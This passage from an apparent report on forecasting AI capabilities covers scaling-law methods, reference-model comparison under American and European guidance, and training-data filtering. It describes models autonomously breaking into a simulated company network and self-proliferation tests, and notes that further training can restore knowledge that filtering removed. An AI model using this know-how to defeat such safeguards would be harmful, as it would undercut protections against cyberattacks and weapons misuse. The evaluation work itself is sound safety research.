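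- On inverse tasks, scores got worse as loss fell.
- On nonmonotonic tasks, they changed direction along the way.
- Noisy tasks improved overall, but with so much scatter that the trend was hard to use.
- Trendless tasks showed no clear relationship at all.
- Breakthrough tasks stayed flat and then rose sharply.

Later papers cite this result as evidence that most such laws fail to extrapolate, which slightly overstates what the test showed. Lourie and colleagues measured how well the data fit a straight line, and some breakthrough tasks might be predictable with an S-curve. A task can also look trendless because the models in the sample are too similar. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, had no visible trend in one study but a clearer one in another, whose models covered a wider range of losses. The 39 percent figure is therefore a good reason to check each task before trusting its curve,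 but it isn't the success rate of forecasts in general.

Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of text used to measure loss can change the conclusion. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on one dataset seemed to improve faster than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on web text. When they measured loss on computer code, the order reversed. OpenAI's published losses come from a set of its own code, so a curve relating them to biological knowledge, for example, might look quite different if loss were measured on other text.

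The best evidence for using loss to predict abilities comes from *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), in which models of different sizes and training setups all fell on a single curve. For the hard benchmarks, however, that curve shows the probability models assign to a reference answer, and the small and medium models still produced almost no correct answers.

Forecasters can partly tell in advance which tasks will be hard to predict. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much a small model's task loss fluctuated near the end of its training. Tasks with larger fluctuations tended to have larger final forecast errors (a correlation of 0.82). The researchers had left two noisy benchmarks, including BoolQ, out of their main set of eight, which helps explain why their results look better than the 39 percent figure would suggest.

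### Finding a signal in models that still fail

Small models usually score zero on difficult tasks, and a curve fitted only to zeros is useless for predicting how larger models will score. Predicting from other models' public benchmark scores has the same weakness, because some of those models must first succeed at the task.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, got around this by giving small models extra training on the task. They took partly trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model that did no better than chance and trained each on different amounts of task data. The extra training made the ability appear in weaker models, and more data made it appear earlier still. They fitted this formula to the loss at which improvement began:

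E(D) = k · log(D)^α + C

D is now the number of training examples for the task, and k, α and C are fitted values. To predict when an ordinary model would start to succeed, they reduced D to the handful of examples that a user might put in a prompt. They then checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true one. How far ahead the method worked depended on the task. On MMLU, a broad exam, it succeeded using models with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show the ability. The figure was 3.9 times for school math problems, 2.3 for judging whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 for common-sense questions.

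A forecast that needs a model with a quarter of the planned model's compute doesn't give much warning. Building that smaller model is itself a major project, and by the time it exists the developer may have started the larger run. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming score covered a factor of 1,000 in compute, but its smaller models could already solve some of the problems. An error of 0.1 in loss can also be significant. The whole improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra was 0.143 on OpenAI's scale, although that scale uses a different text. Snell and colleagues warn that extra training may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

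Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, looked for a way to forecast performance without any extra training. They gave a model a problem with a worked solution and recorded how well it predicted each token of the solution, because a model that can't solve a problem may still recognize the crucial steps. They combined ten measures, such as whether the solution's next token was among the model's top five guesses, with eight ways of weighting the tokens to get 80 proxy metrics, or indirect measures of ability.

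In the first experiment, they ranked 18 models on six difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. They chose and combined the metrics using four benchmarks and tested the ranking on the other two, repeating this for every possible split. The average rank correlation with the models' true scores was 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Ranking by loss on ordinary web text gave a correlation of only 0.36. The "expert" solutions came from three strong AI models, and the researchers kept the incorrect ones, so the method can tolerate some mistakes.

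Another experiment used small models to rank 25 training datasets by how good a billion-parameter model each would produce. The best metric ordered more than 85 percent of dataset pairs correctly, using small models with about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute. Testing the small models directly on the benchmarks took roughly 10,000 times more compute to reach the same accuracy.

These two experiments produce rankings. A safety team told that its planned model will be the best of five at writing exploits still doesn't know whether the model will cross a threshold. The third experiment predicted scores. Patel and colleagues used the first 80,000 steps of one model's pretraining to predict its accuracy at 1.4 million steps on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Predictions from the proxy metric had an average error of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for loss and 5.5 for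 compute. But no metric was best on every benchmark, and on one of them loss was off by 0.1 points and the proxy metric by 4.9. The experiment also predicted a model's later scores from its own early training, which is easier than predicting a large model's scores from small models.

The most promising method for that harder problem is newer. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made benchmarks easier by showing models part of the solution. They might reveal the first 30 percent of it, or hide a random 70 percent of its words. They then fitted a single S-curve to the quantity

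β₁C + β₂H + β₃

C is the logarithm of training compute (or of model size), H is the amount of help, and the βs are fitted values. The small models succeed with enough help, and their results show how help trades off against compute. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for a larger model working alone.

In a variant where a stronger model helps choose each token, forecasts from small models came within 3 points of the score of a model with a thousand times more compute, which got 25.9 percent on school math problems. A standard curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. Hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3 across five families of models and three benchmarks. When van Adrichem and colleagues used only one training run at each size, the average error of the forecasts made with the stronger model's help rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The main results also leave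 out cases where even the largest model scored zero, so they give little idea of how often the method would raise a false alarm.

### Predicting dangerous tasks

The methods above have been tested on school math, science questions and programming exercises. Patel and colleagues did not test their method on agents, and van Adrichem and colleagues did not try hints on safety evaluations, though they consider it a worthwhile next step. No one appears to have published a study in which they predicted a model's score on a dangerous task from scaled-down models and then checked the prediction, though developers may have done so privately.

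Performance on dangerous tasks is hard to forecast because small models fail them completely, the tasks are long, and each attempt can be expensive. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt by a frontier model at the simulated networks of the UK government's AI Security Institute costs roughly $3,000 to $5,000. The methods that work best on models that fail a task also need worked solutions or task-specific training. For a biological weapon, the developer would have to write down the instructions it wants to keep out of reach, or train a small model to follow them.

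The closest existing practice is to divide a dangerous task into milestones. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends this because gradual progress through milestones gives more warning than a pass or fail on the whole task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes an early example by Phuong and colleagues, who tested two of Google's Gemini models on self-proliferation. On one task with four milestones, they started each model at the beginning of every milestone ten times, and each model failed all 40 attempts. From this they calculated an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the whole task.

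That figure is so small only because the calculation multiplies across the four milestones and treats what is unknown about each as independent. By the same statistical method, ten failures at a single milestone, or at the whole task, would give an upper limit of about 28 percent. If one improvement, such as better use of tools, would help with all four milestones, the true chance could rise much faster than the calculation allows. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* also cites a finding by Højmark and colleagues that estimates from milestones can be lower than the success rate on the full task. An agent working from the start may reach a milestone by a different route from the one the testers prepared.

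Phuong and colleagues' number is for models that already existed. To forecast a planned model's abilities, a developer would have to test successive models on the same milestones, predict the planned model's success rate at each milestone, and include the uncertainty in those predictions when estimating success on the whole task. If the evidence suggests a success rate of 85 to 95 percent on each step of a ten-step attack, the forecast for the whole attack ranges from about 20 to 60 percent, even before allowing for steps that depend on one another.

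## Comparing the planned model with existing models

A developer whose small models all fail at a dangerous task can instead compare the planned model with a large existing model that has been thoroughly tested, called the reference model. This comparison requires no new training. The reference model has been through post-training, so its results include abilities that scaled-down models lack, and months of real use may have shown what attackers can do with it. But it may differ from the planned model in data, design, post-training and tools all at once, whereas a scaled-down model shares the planned model's recipe.

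If the planned model will be no more capable than a reference model whose risks are acceptable, its own risks are probably acceptable too. If it will be more capable, the developer has to estimate by how much. That estimate is harder to get right, but frontier developers usually need it because they train new models to surpass the old ones.

### The American guideline

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wrote instructions for this comparison in a voluntary guideline, NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The comparison is Practice 1.3 in the first draft (2024) and Practice 1.1 in the second draft (2025), where Practice 1.3 covers risk assessment. The institute calls a reference model a "proxy model".

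The 2024 version has four steps:

1. Find similar models whose capabilities of concern someone has already measured.
2. Compare their characteristics with those of the planned model, and estimate how its performance will compare with theirs.
3. Judge how uncertain the estimate is. This depends on how different the models are, how those differences should affect their abilities, and how reliable and complete the older models' evaluations are.
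4. If the estimate is uncertain and the planned model might pose a significant risk, rely less on the forecast, for example by testing the model periodically during development.

In the 2025 version, the institute told developers to start with widely used and well-studied models, then look at much weaker and much stronger ones. If a weaker model already presents some risk of misuse, the developer should prioritize measuring the planned model for that risk. The institute also wanted developers to collect real-world evidence of how often people misuse the reference model, how useful it is for harmful tasks, and how well its safeguards work. When the forecast is uncertain, the developer should consider planning stronger protections and testing more often.

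Neither draft lists which similarities to check. According to the 2025 draft, more or better training data, more compute and more parameters often improve performance, but they predict particular abilities imprecisely. The draft also mentions the resources available to develop the model. A thorough comparison would add post-training, tools, the time allowed for reasoning, and what the training data contains. In its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*, the policy think tank IAPS asked the institute to also consider "available affordances", the opportunities to act that a model's surroundings give it. Two models with identical weights can have very different affordances if only one can run code on the internet.

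The central definition in the 2025 draft is circular. It defines proxy models as deployed models that may have similar capabilities to the planned one, but the planned model's capabilities are what the forecaster is trying to find out. In practice, a forecaster would have to choose reference models by their inputs, such as compute and data, or pick one model that is probably weaker than the planned one and another that is probably stronger. The word "deployed" is also awkward because it favours models with a record of real use, while a developer's closest match is often an unreleased internal model.

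The two drafts differ in what a developer should document. Under the 2024 version, the developer keeps the estimates it made before development and the relevant measurements it took afterwards, so anyone who has both can score the forecast. Under the 2025 version, the developer records which reference models it used, which of their capabilities matter for misuse, and how it expects the planned model to differ from them. This makes the reasoning easier to check, but the 2025 version no longer includes the later measurements. However, a separate suggested practice is to compare past risk predictions with the real-world effects of reference models, where that information is accessible. A developer that wants to learn from its mistakes should keep all of these records.

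FAS, an American science policy organisation, praised the 2024 draft for having developers assess risks before a model exists. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version, although it has published later documents in the same series. The institute, now called CAISSI, has also changed its leadership. In early November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Later that month it requested comments on a different draft, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced. "Uplift" is the improvement in what people can do when AI helps them. Developers can still use the 2025 draft as a voluntary checklist.

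### Allowing for more compute and better methods

The guideline has developers estimate the effect of each difference without explaining how. Compute and training methods are the easiest differences to put into numbers, because forecasters can combine them into effective compute. Suppose the planned model uses C₁ operations and the reference model C₀, methods improve by a factor of m each year, and the planned model's recipe is t years newer. The planned model then has this many times the reference model's effective compute:

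(C₁ / C₀) × m^t

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that methods improve about sixfold a year. At that rate, if the planned model uses four times as much compute as the reference model and its recipe is half a year newer, its effective compute is 4 × √6, or about 9.8, times as large. A developer that counted only operations would allow for a factor of four. Even with no extra compute, a recipe one year newer would multiply effective compute by about six.

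The answer depends heavily on the assumed rate of improvement, as the table shows for a model with four times the compute.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Half a year newer | Nine months newer | One year newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| 3 times | 6.9 | 9.1 | 12 |
| 6 times | 9.8 | 15 | 24 |
| 10 times | 12.6 | 22 | 40 |

Patel and Han's experiments with small models give the lowest rate. The gains from data and the gains from designs and training methods multiply to 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year, far below sixfold. Part of the gap may be real, since frontier developers keep many of their improvements secret and some methods may help large models more than small ones.

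Another part may come from the benchmarks. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, point out that newer models need much less compute to reach a given benchmark score, but that developers have also been choosing training data that looks more and more like the benchmarks. Comparing models from different years mixes these two effects. If half of the apparent improvement comes from practice on test-like questions, a forecaster who applies the full sixfold rate to an untested skill will overestimate that skill. The forecaster could also underestimate a skill that a developer has concentrated on, such as finding software flaws, because the developer's models may have improved at it much faster than the average rate.

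The forecaster also has to measure the time between models from when each developer settled its recipe, because a reference model may have gone on sale months later. If counting from the release date gives six months when the true gap is nine, the ratio at sixfold yearly improvement will come out as 9.8 instead of 15.

Effective compute doesn't by itself predict how often a model will complete a dangerous task. Suppose the reference model completes 20 percent of a set of hacking exercises, which is odds of one to four, or 0.25, and results from the developer's earlier models suggest that the odds rise fourfold with each tenfold increase in effective compute. With 9.8 times the effective compute, the planned model should have odds of about 1 and complete 50 percent of the exercises. At Patel and Han's slower rate of improvement, the forecast is 41 percent.

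That error looks tolerable, but the assumed link between compute and success matters more. If the odds of success only double with each tenfold increase in compute, the forecast is 33 percent. If they rise tenfold, it is 71 percent. A forecaster can estimate this link from earlier models in the same family if those models took the same test with similar elicitation, but not from a single reference model.

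### The European test for a similarly safe model

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) uses a comparison that does not require estimating how much stronger a model will be. Under Appendix 2 of its safety and security chapter, a developer can skip some of the code's other duties if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer has to make the comparison separately for each kind of severe risk, so a model could pass for biological weapons and fail for cyberattacks.

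The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025 or have been through the code's full process of risk assessment and mitigation. The developer must also know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. Under the code, this condition counts as met if the developer built the model itself. Finally, there must be no other good reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

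The planned model then has to pass three checks. First, the developer must foresee no materially different way the model could cause the harm in question. Second, the model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant, inexpensive, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible errors and small gains that don't materially increase the risk. Third, the developer must know of no difference in the models' design, abilities, tendencies, affordances or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk. In each check, the developer must leave enough safety margin for measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model.

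The margin can be large. Suppose a reference model completes 40 of 100 tasks and the new model completes 38. Chance could easily produce that result even if the new model were better. If the two results are treated as independent, the new model would have to score about 11 points below the reference model before the developer could be 95 percent confident that it was no more capable. With 1,000 tasks, the margin falls to under 4 points. Comparing the models task by task on the same tasks would usually reduce it further. These margins don't account for errors that a longer test can't remove, such as weaker elicitation of one of the models.

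Requiring a safe reference model improves on one of the examples in the American draft. In that example, laboratory studies have found that model A gives people meaningful help in making a virus. Model B does significantly worse than model A on questions about laboratory problems, and its developer concludes that model B's risk is manageable. But model B could be weaker than model A and still be dangerous. The conclusion would be much easier to support if the studies had found that model A gave little useful help. When model A is dangerous, the developer also needs to know how much weaker a model must be before it is no longer dangerous.

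The European test can't be completed before training, because it requires benchmark scores from the planned model. A forecaster could substitute scores predicted from smaller training runs, then repeat the check on unfinished versions of the model. The result would be provisional, and the safety margin would have to cover errors in the predictions as well as in the tests. Predicting scores is usually unnecessary for a frontier model. If a developer plans to beat every existing model at programming, it can already expect the new model to fail the test for cyberattacks.

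### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

A dangerous capability can improve sharply from one model to the next. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes tests on a cyber range, a simulated company network that models try to break into. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took over the network unaided in every run it completed, which the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done.

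The attack was easier than it would be in reality because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The comparison with Sol is fair only if Sol had the same advantage. Even so, the network was hardened and contained no deliberately planted way in, and GPT-6 Astra did original security research to get through it. The institute considered the result consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the model.

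A forecaster who used Sol as the reference model would have started from a success rate of zero. The odds in the calculation above would also have been zero, and would have stayed there however much effective compute was added. If Sol's success rate had instead been 1 in 100, raising it to 95 percent would require the odds to grow almost 1,900-fold. If the odds rise fourfold with each tenfold increase in effective compute, that would take more than 200,000 times as much effective compute, far more than one generation of models could plausibly add.

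The curve that described the easier exercises would therefore have been useless here. A plausible explanation is that the attack included a step, such as finding an unknown flaw, that Sol could almost never complete and Astra nearly always could. Knowing where Sol usually stopped would have helped a forecaster. If Sol had regularly completed every step but one, the sensible forecast would have been that the next model might well complete the whole attack.

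Other developers' models also offered some warning. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a smaller, weakly defended network at the same institute. Even a forecaster at OpenAI would have considered that result if they had followed the American guideline's advice to look at less similar models. It would have justified preparing for success on harder networks, but not predicting a date, because nobody had yet seen how long models take to get from an easy network to a hardened one (it took less than eight months).

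Both sets of instructions would still have led to a reasonable decision about Astra. The European test would have ruled out treating it as similar to Sol as soon as its higher scores came in. Under the American procedure, the forecast's high uncertainty would have led to frequent testing and stronger protections. Both are more useful for deciding that a comparison is not good enough than for predicting the size of a jump.

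The next comparison will have the opposite problem, because GPT-6.2 Astra also beat the network in every run it completed. Its median cost was $168, far below the several thousand dollars that van Adrichem and colleagues estimated for an attempt at the institute's networks. A future model could match Astra's score and still be far more dangerous, since any two models that succeed every time get the same score. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advised developers to check that a test has "headroom", or room for scores to improve. Without that check, the European requirement that scores be no higher is of little value.

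### When a reference model misleads

A forecaster adjusting for differences between models is making claims about cause and effect. To say that four times the compute will raise a score by 15 points is to say what would happen if the developer changed the compute and nothing else. König and colleagues define the effect of a change to a training recipe as

effect = expected result with the change − expected result without it

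The ideal way to measure the effect of a change is to train full-size models with and without it, which almost nobody can afford. Comparing existing models costs almost nothing, but those models also differ in many other ways. König and colleagues call anything that influences both the change and the result a confounder. Calendar time is the clearest example, because newer models tend to have newer designs, better data and more practice on tasks like those in benchmarks. No amount of data about existing models can prove that a forecaster has accounted for every confounder.

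Confounding is less of a problem for a forecaster who just extends a trend. If scores have risen for years, the next model will probably score higher, whatever the cause. The forecast is less reliable when the planned model breaks the pattern. If data and compute improved together in past models, a developer that greatly increases compute but keeps its old data will get less improvement than the trend would imply, and one that adopts an unusually good new dataset could get more.

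Effects can also vary between model families. König and colleagues cite evidence that the fitted values in scaling laws change with the mixture of training data, and that conclusions about which data is best can reverse when other training settings change. Averaging over more families reduces random error, but the average may not describe the planned model's family. An older model from the same developer is therefore often a better starting point than a rival's newer model, even if the rival's model has a more similar overall score.

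Facts about other companies' models are often secret as well. Developers of closed models routinely withhold even the number of parameters, and many who release their weights don't disclose their training data. The data mixture alone can have thousands of components, while only a small number of large training runs have thorough public records. Researchers sometimes use substitutes for the missing facts, such as how well a model predicts text on a subject instead of how much of that text it trained on. This adds another source of error, since a model may predict biology papers well for reasons other than having trained on many of them.

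Inexpensive tests can be misleading in a similar way. König and colleagues report that methods for estimating a benchmark score from a small sample of its questions fail for the most capable models. The European test relies on inexpensive benchmarks, so developers using it on models near the frontier should check that a short test ranks the models in the same order as a full one.

A developer can test its comparison method before relying on it. It could take the last two models it finished, hide the newer one's results, and have someone predict them from the older one's. Repeating this for several pairs would show how large the errors usually are and whether they tend to go in one direction. It could also train two small models that differ only in the data or design change it is most unsure about. This would isolate the effect of that change, though the effect might differ at full size. König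 and colleagues recommend using several methods in parallel where possible, because each has different weaknesses.

### Developers behind the frontier

Comparison is most useful to companies whose models are weaker than those already on the market. METR has drafted a sample framework for such developers, who rarely have the staff or money for extensive dangerous-capability testing. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also considered comparison especially valuable for organisations with limited resources. If a company expects its planned model to do much worse at programming than several well-tested public models, it has some evidence that the model won't be unusually good at finding software flaws.

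General benchmarks are weaker evidence for a specialised model. A small company that trained on virology data could be close to the frontier in virology while years behind on general benchmarks. It therefore has to compare models on the capability of concern, or at least on closely related tasks. For cybersecurity, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggested capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. These are smaller and simpler than real attacks, so a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, but a score well below those of public models is some reassurance. The institute advised consulting several independent experts on the link between the puzzles and real attacks.

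A less capable model isn't always less risky. A leading model may run on its developer's own computers, with monitoring and safeguards, while the company building a weaker model plans to let anyone download its weights and train it further. The company should therefore compare its model with others that people can use in the same way, and the European test's check on affordances and safeguards would raise the same issue. The company may also struggle to meet the European conditions for a reference model if the best-tested models belong to rivals who disclose little about them.

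A company that is behind can also catch up. At sixfold improvement a year, a recipe that is one year newer makes up for having only a sixth of the compute. Such a company can choose in advance a benchmark score, well below the scores of models known to be dangerous, at which it will begin full testing for dangerous capabilities. It then needs to check the planned model's score during training, because the model may pass that threshold before training ends.

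## What the training data shows about future capabilities

Training data can give a model specialist abilities that its compute and general benchmark scores don't reveal, as with the small company that trained a model on virology data. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* calls for full testing of any model specially trained on chemical or biological data, and the American guideline also has developers consider training data.

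Including specialist data in the training set raises the forecast for abilities that depend on it, and removing that data lowers it. If a stronger model wrote some of the data, the planned model may be more capable than expected from its own compute, because it learns from answers that took far more compute to produce.

Adding relevant data makes a difference even in small models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, wanted to remove medical knowledge from models, so they needed to start with models that had this knowledge. Even their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did poorly on medical tests after training on ordinary web text, so they switched to a more educational selection of web pages to get a reasonable starting point.

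### Updating a forecast after a data audit

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the planned model will be able to help with a dangerous laboratory task. Auditors then search the training data for specialist text about the task and find none. How far the estimate should fall depends on how likely this clean result was in each case. Say it had an 80 percent chance if the model will lack the ability and a 20 percent chance if the model will have it. Bayes' rule gives the new estimate:

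P(ability | clean audit) = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

In this formula, p is the estimate before the audit, a is the chance of a clean result if the model will have the ability, and b is the chance of a clean result if it won't. With these numbers, the estimate after the audit is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.40), or 20 percent. The value of b is below 100 percent because a dataset can contain some specialist text without the model learning enough from it to be dangerous.

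Suppose the auditors searched only English web pages and skipped the licensed textbooks and the data for later training stages. They could easily find nothing even if the model will have the ability. If the chance of finding nothing in that case is 60 percent instead of 20, a clean result lowers the estimated chance that the model will have the ability only to 43 percent.

| Chance of a clean result if the model will have the ability | Chance of a clean result if it won't | Estimate after a clean result | Estimate if auditors find specialist data |
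|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 40% | 80% | 33% | 75% |
| 60% | 80% | 43% | 67% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |

A weak audit is still worth doing, because any specialist data it finds is informative. In the 60 percent case, finding such data raises the estimate by 17 points, while finding none lowers it by only 7. The final estimate also depends on the starting one. A forecaster who was 90 percent sure the model would have the ability should still be 69 percent sure if the strong audit in the top row finds no specialist data.

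Reading a sample of the training data is usually a weak way to audit it. Pretraining datasets contain at least hundreds of millions of documents. If 500 documents out of 500 million describe the dangerous task, someone who reads 10,000 at random has about a 1 percent chance of seeing one. Auditors therefore need software that searches the whole dataset. The best evidence on how well such software works comes from researchers who used it to filter training data and then trained models on what was left.

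### Experiments that removed dangerous knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough public experiment. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model trained on unfiltered data, and the others on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary. One version removed every flagged document, which was about 8 percent of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9 percent in a shorter final part. In a gentler version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents from the final part, and the filter removed only about 5 percent of that part. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the compute used for training.

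O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on questions from WMDP, a public benchmark of weapons-related knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer to the original biology questions scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In another version, the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and filtering did not noticeably reduce their general abilities.

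Anthropic's filter had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, with and without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Random guessing would score 25 percent, so the filter cut the model's accuracy above chance by a third. Even the unfiltered model scored only slightly above chance, so it is hard to predict how the same filter would affect a frontier model. Chen and colleagues also chose a filter setting that caused no significant drop on any test of harmless capabilities, while O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

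Chen and colleagues tested several filters on harmful and harmless documents written by an AI model. The best filter was a large model with written instructions about what counts as harmful. But when they added it as a second check on real pretraining data, the score of the model trained on that data rose slightly on the weapons questions instead of falling. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones. A developer that reports only its filter's accuracy on test documents therefore gives auditors weak evidence about what the planned model will know.

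To measure the effect of filtering training data, Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on text without medical content, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They then calculated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. When they removed whole documents, the largest model did about as well as an unfiltered one trained with 1/30 of the compute. When they instead removed individual medical words and phrases from all documents, the fraction was 1/7,000. A forecaster could therefore treat a filtered model as having less effective compute for the filtered subject. The size of the reduction depends on the filter's quality, and Rathi and Radford found that even a few extra labelling errors made filtering much less effective.

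In these experiments, filtering also had a larger effect on larger models, because the unfiltered models improved faster with size than the filtered ones. A developer that tests its filter on scaled-down models may therefore underestimate the filter's effect on the planned model. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a subject from the few documents the filter misses.

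Later training can restore knowledge that filtering removed, and a model that never learned a fact can still use it when given a document that contains it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did well on biology questions when the relevant passage came with the question. Filtering should therefore lower the capability estimate more for a model working from memory than for one that can search the web. It is also less reassuring for a model whose weights anyone can download and train further.

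### Models of proteins and DNA

Filtering is also the usual safeguard for biological models, which learn from sequences of proteins or DNA instead of ordinary text. Evo 2 trained on 9 trillion DNA base pairs, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. ScienceBlog reports that when they tested the model afterward, it did no better than chance on some tasks involving these viruses.

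That result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well Evo 2 would have done with the missing genomes. To measure the effect of filtering, researchers need two models that differ only in their training data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein. For viral proteins, the correlation between the unfiltered models' rankings and laboratory results rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest. For models trained without viral proteins, it rose by only 0.071, a little over a third as much. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 for both kinds of model.

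The filter's effect varied widely between viruses. Retroviruses accounted for most of the average effect, and for some other families the filter made almost no difference. A forecaster who knows only that a developer removed "viral data" therefore can't assume the model will predict every virus poorly. The amount of data removed is also a poor guide to the size of the effect. At 650 million parameters, removing 42 times as many entries increased the average effect on the models' loss by a factor of only about 1.6.

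Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and data, so chance may explain some of the differences between models. They also found that a modest amount of further training restored most of the lost ability. They tested how well the models predict properties of viral proteins, but did not test whether anyone could use the models to cause harm.

### Predicting which passages a model will memorise

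Sometimes the danger comes from a particular passage, such as a list of passwords or detailed instructions. The forecaster then needs to know whether the planned model will memorise the passage, that is, be able to reproduce it word for word.

*Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) tested whether smaller models can be used to predict which training passages a larger model will memorise. The study used Pythia, a family of open models that all saw the same data in the same order. A passage counted as memorised if a model, given 32 tokens from it, produced the next 32 exactly. The study then measured how well each smaller model's memorised passages predicted those of the 12-billion-parameter model.

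| Model used for the prediction | Share of its memorised passages that the 12-billion model also memorised | Share of the 12-billion model's memorised passages that it caught |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 96% | 20% |
| 1.4 billion | 93% | 55% |
| 6.9 billion | 88% | 80% |

If a small model memorises a passage, the large one almost certainly will too. But a small model's failure to memorise a passage is only weak evidence that the large one won't, because the smallest model missed four-fifths of what the largest would memorise. Safety teams mostly need to avoid such misses. Testing an unfinished version of the large model also missed many passages. About a sixth of the way through training, the model had memorised only half of the early passages that the finished version could reproduce. The share reached 92 percent only when training was about 86 percent complete.

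*Position* (2026), a paper on how models change during training, still lists this as an open problem. It notes that how often and how recently a model was trained on a passage don't fully determine whether the model memorises it.

Prediction works much better for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) measured how repetitive each passage was, how surprising the original model found it, and how much a single training step on it would improve the model's prediction. They fine-tuned a model once to see which passages it memorised, then trained a classifier to identify those passages from the measurements. The classifier could then rank passages by how likely they were to be memorised in later fine-tuning runs, before those runs began. For ordinary web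 text, the 1 percent of passages it ranked highest contained 92 to 99 percent of those the models later memorised. For chatbot conversations, the top 1 percent contained less than a tenth, partly because the models memorised far more of the conversations.

Larger models also memorise more. In the model family that Borkar and colleagues tested at different sizes, the share of passages memorised grew as N^0.39 to N^0.83, depending on the dataset, where N is the number of parameters. A model with ten times as many parameters would memorise between 2.5 and 7 times as many passages. A forecaster can use this to adjust a small model's result when estimating how much a larger model will memorise.

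These forecasts cover only exact copying. A model can understand and apply a procedure that it can't recite, so a prediction that it won't memorise a dangerous document is much less informative than a prediction that it will, and should lower the estimate of its ability only slightly.

### Training on another model's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually stronger. The student can learn a skill without repeating the search that produced it. If a developer uses 10^25 operations to train a student on answers from a teacher trained with 10^26, a forecaster who counts only the student's compute will probably underestimate its score.

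A sensible correction is to use the teacher as an additional reference model. Suppose a forecast based on the student's compute is a 20 percent success rate on a set of hacking exercises, and the teacher completes 50 percent of them. The forecast should be closer to 50 if the student trained on many of the teacher's solutions to similar exercises, but should stay near 20 if it trained only on the teacher's summaries of news articles. Reinforcement learning could also raise the student's score above the teacher's.

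In September 2026, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, since at least late 2024. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the extraction made training a frontier model much faster and cheaper.

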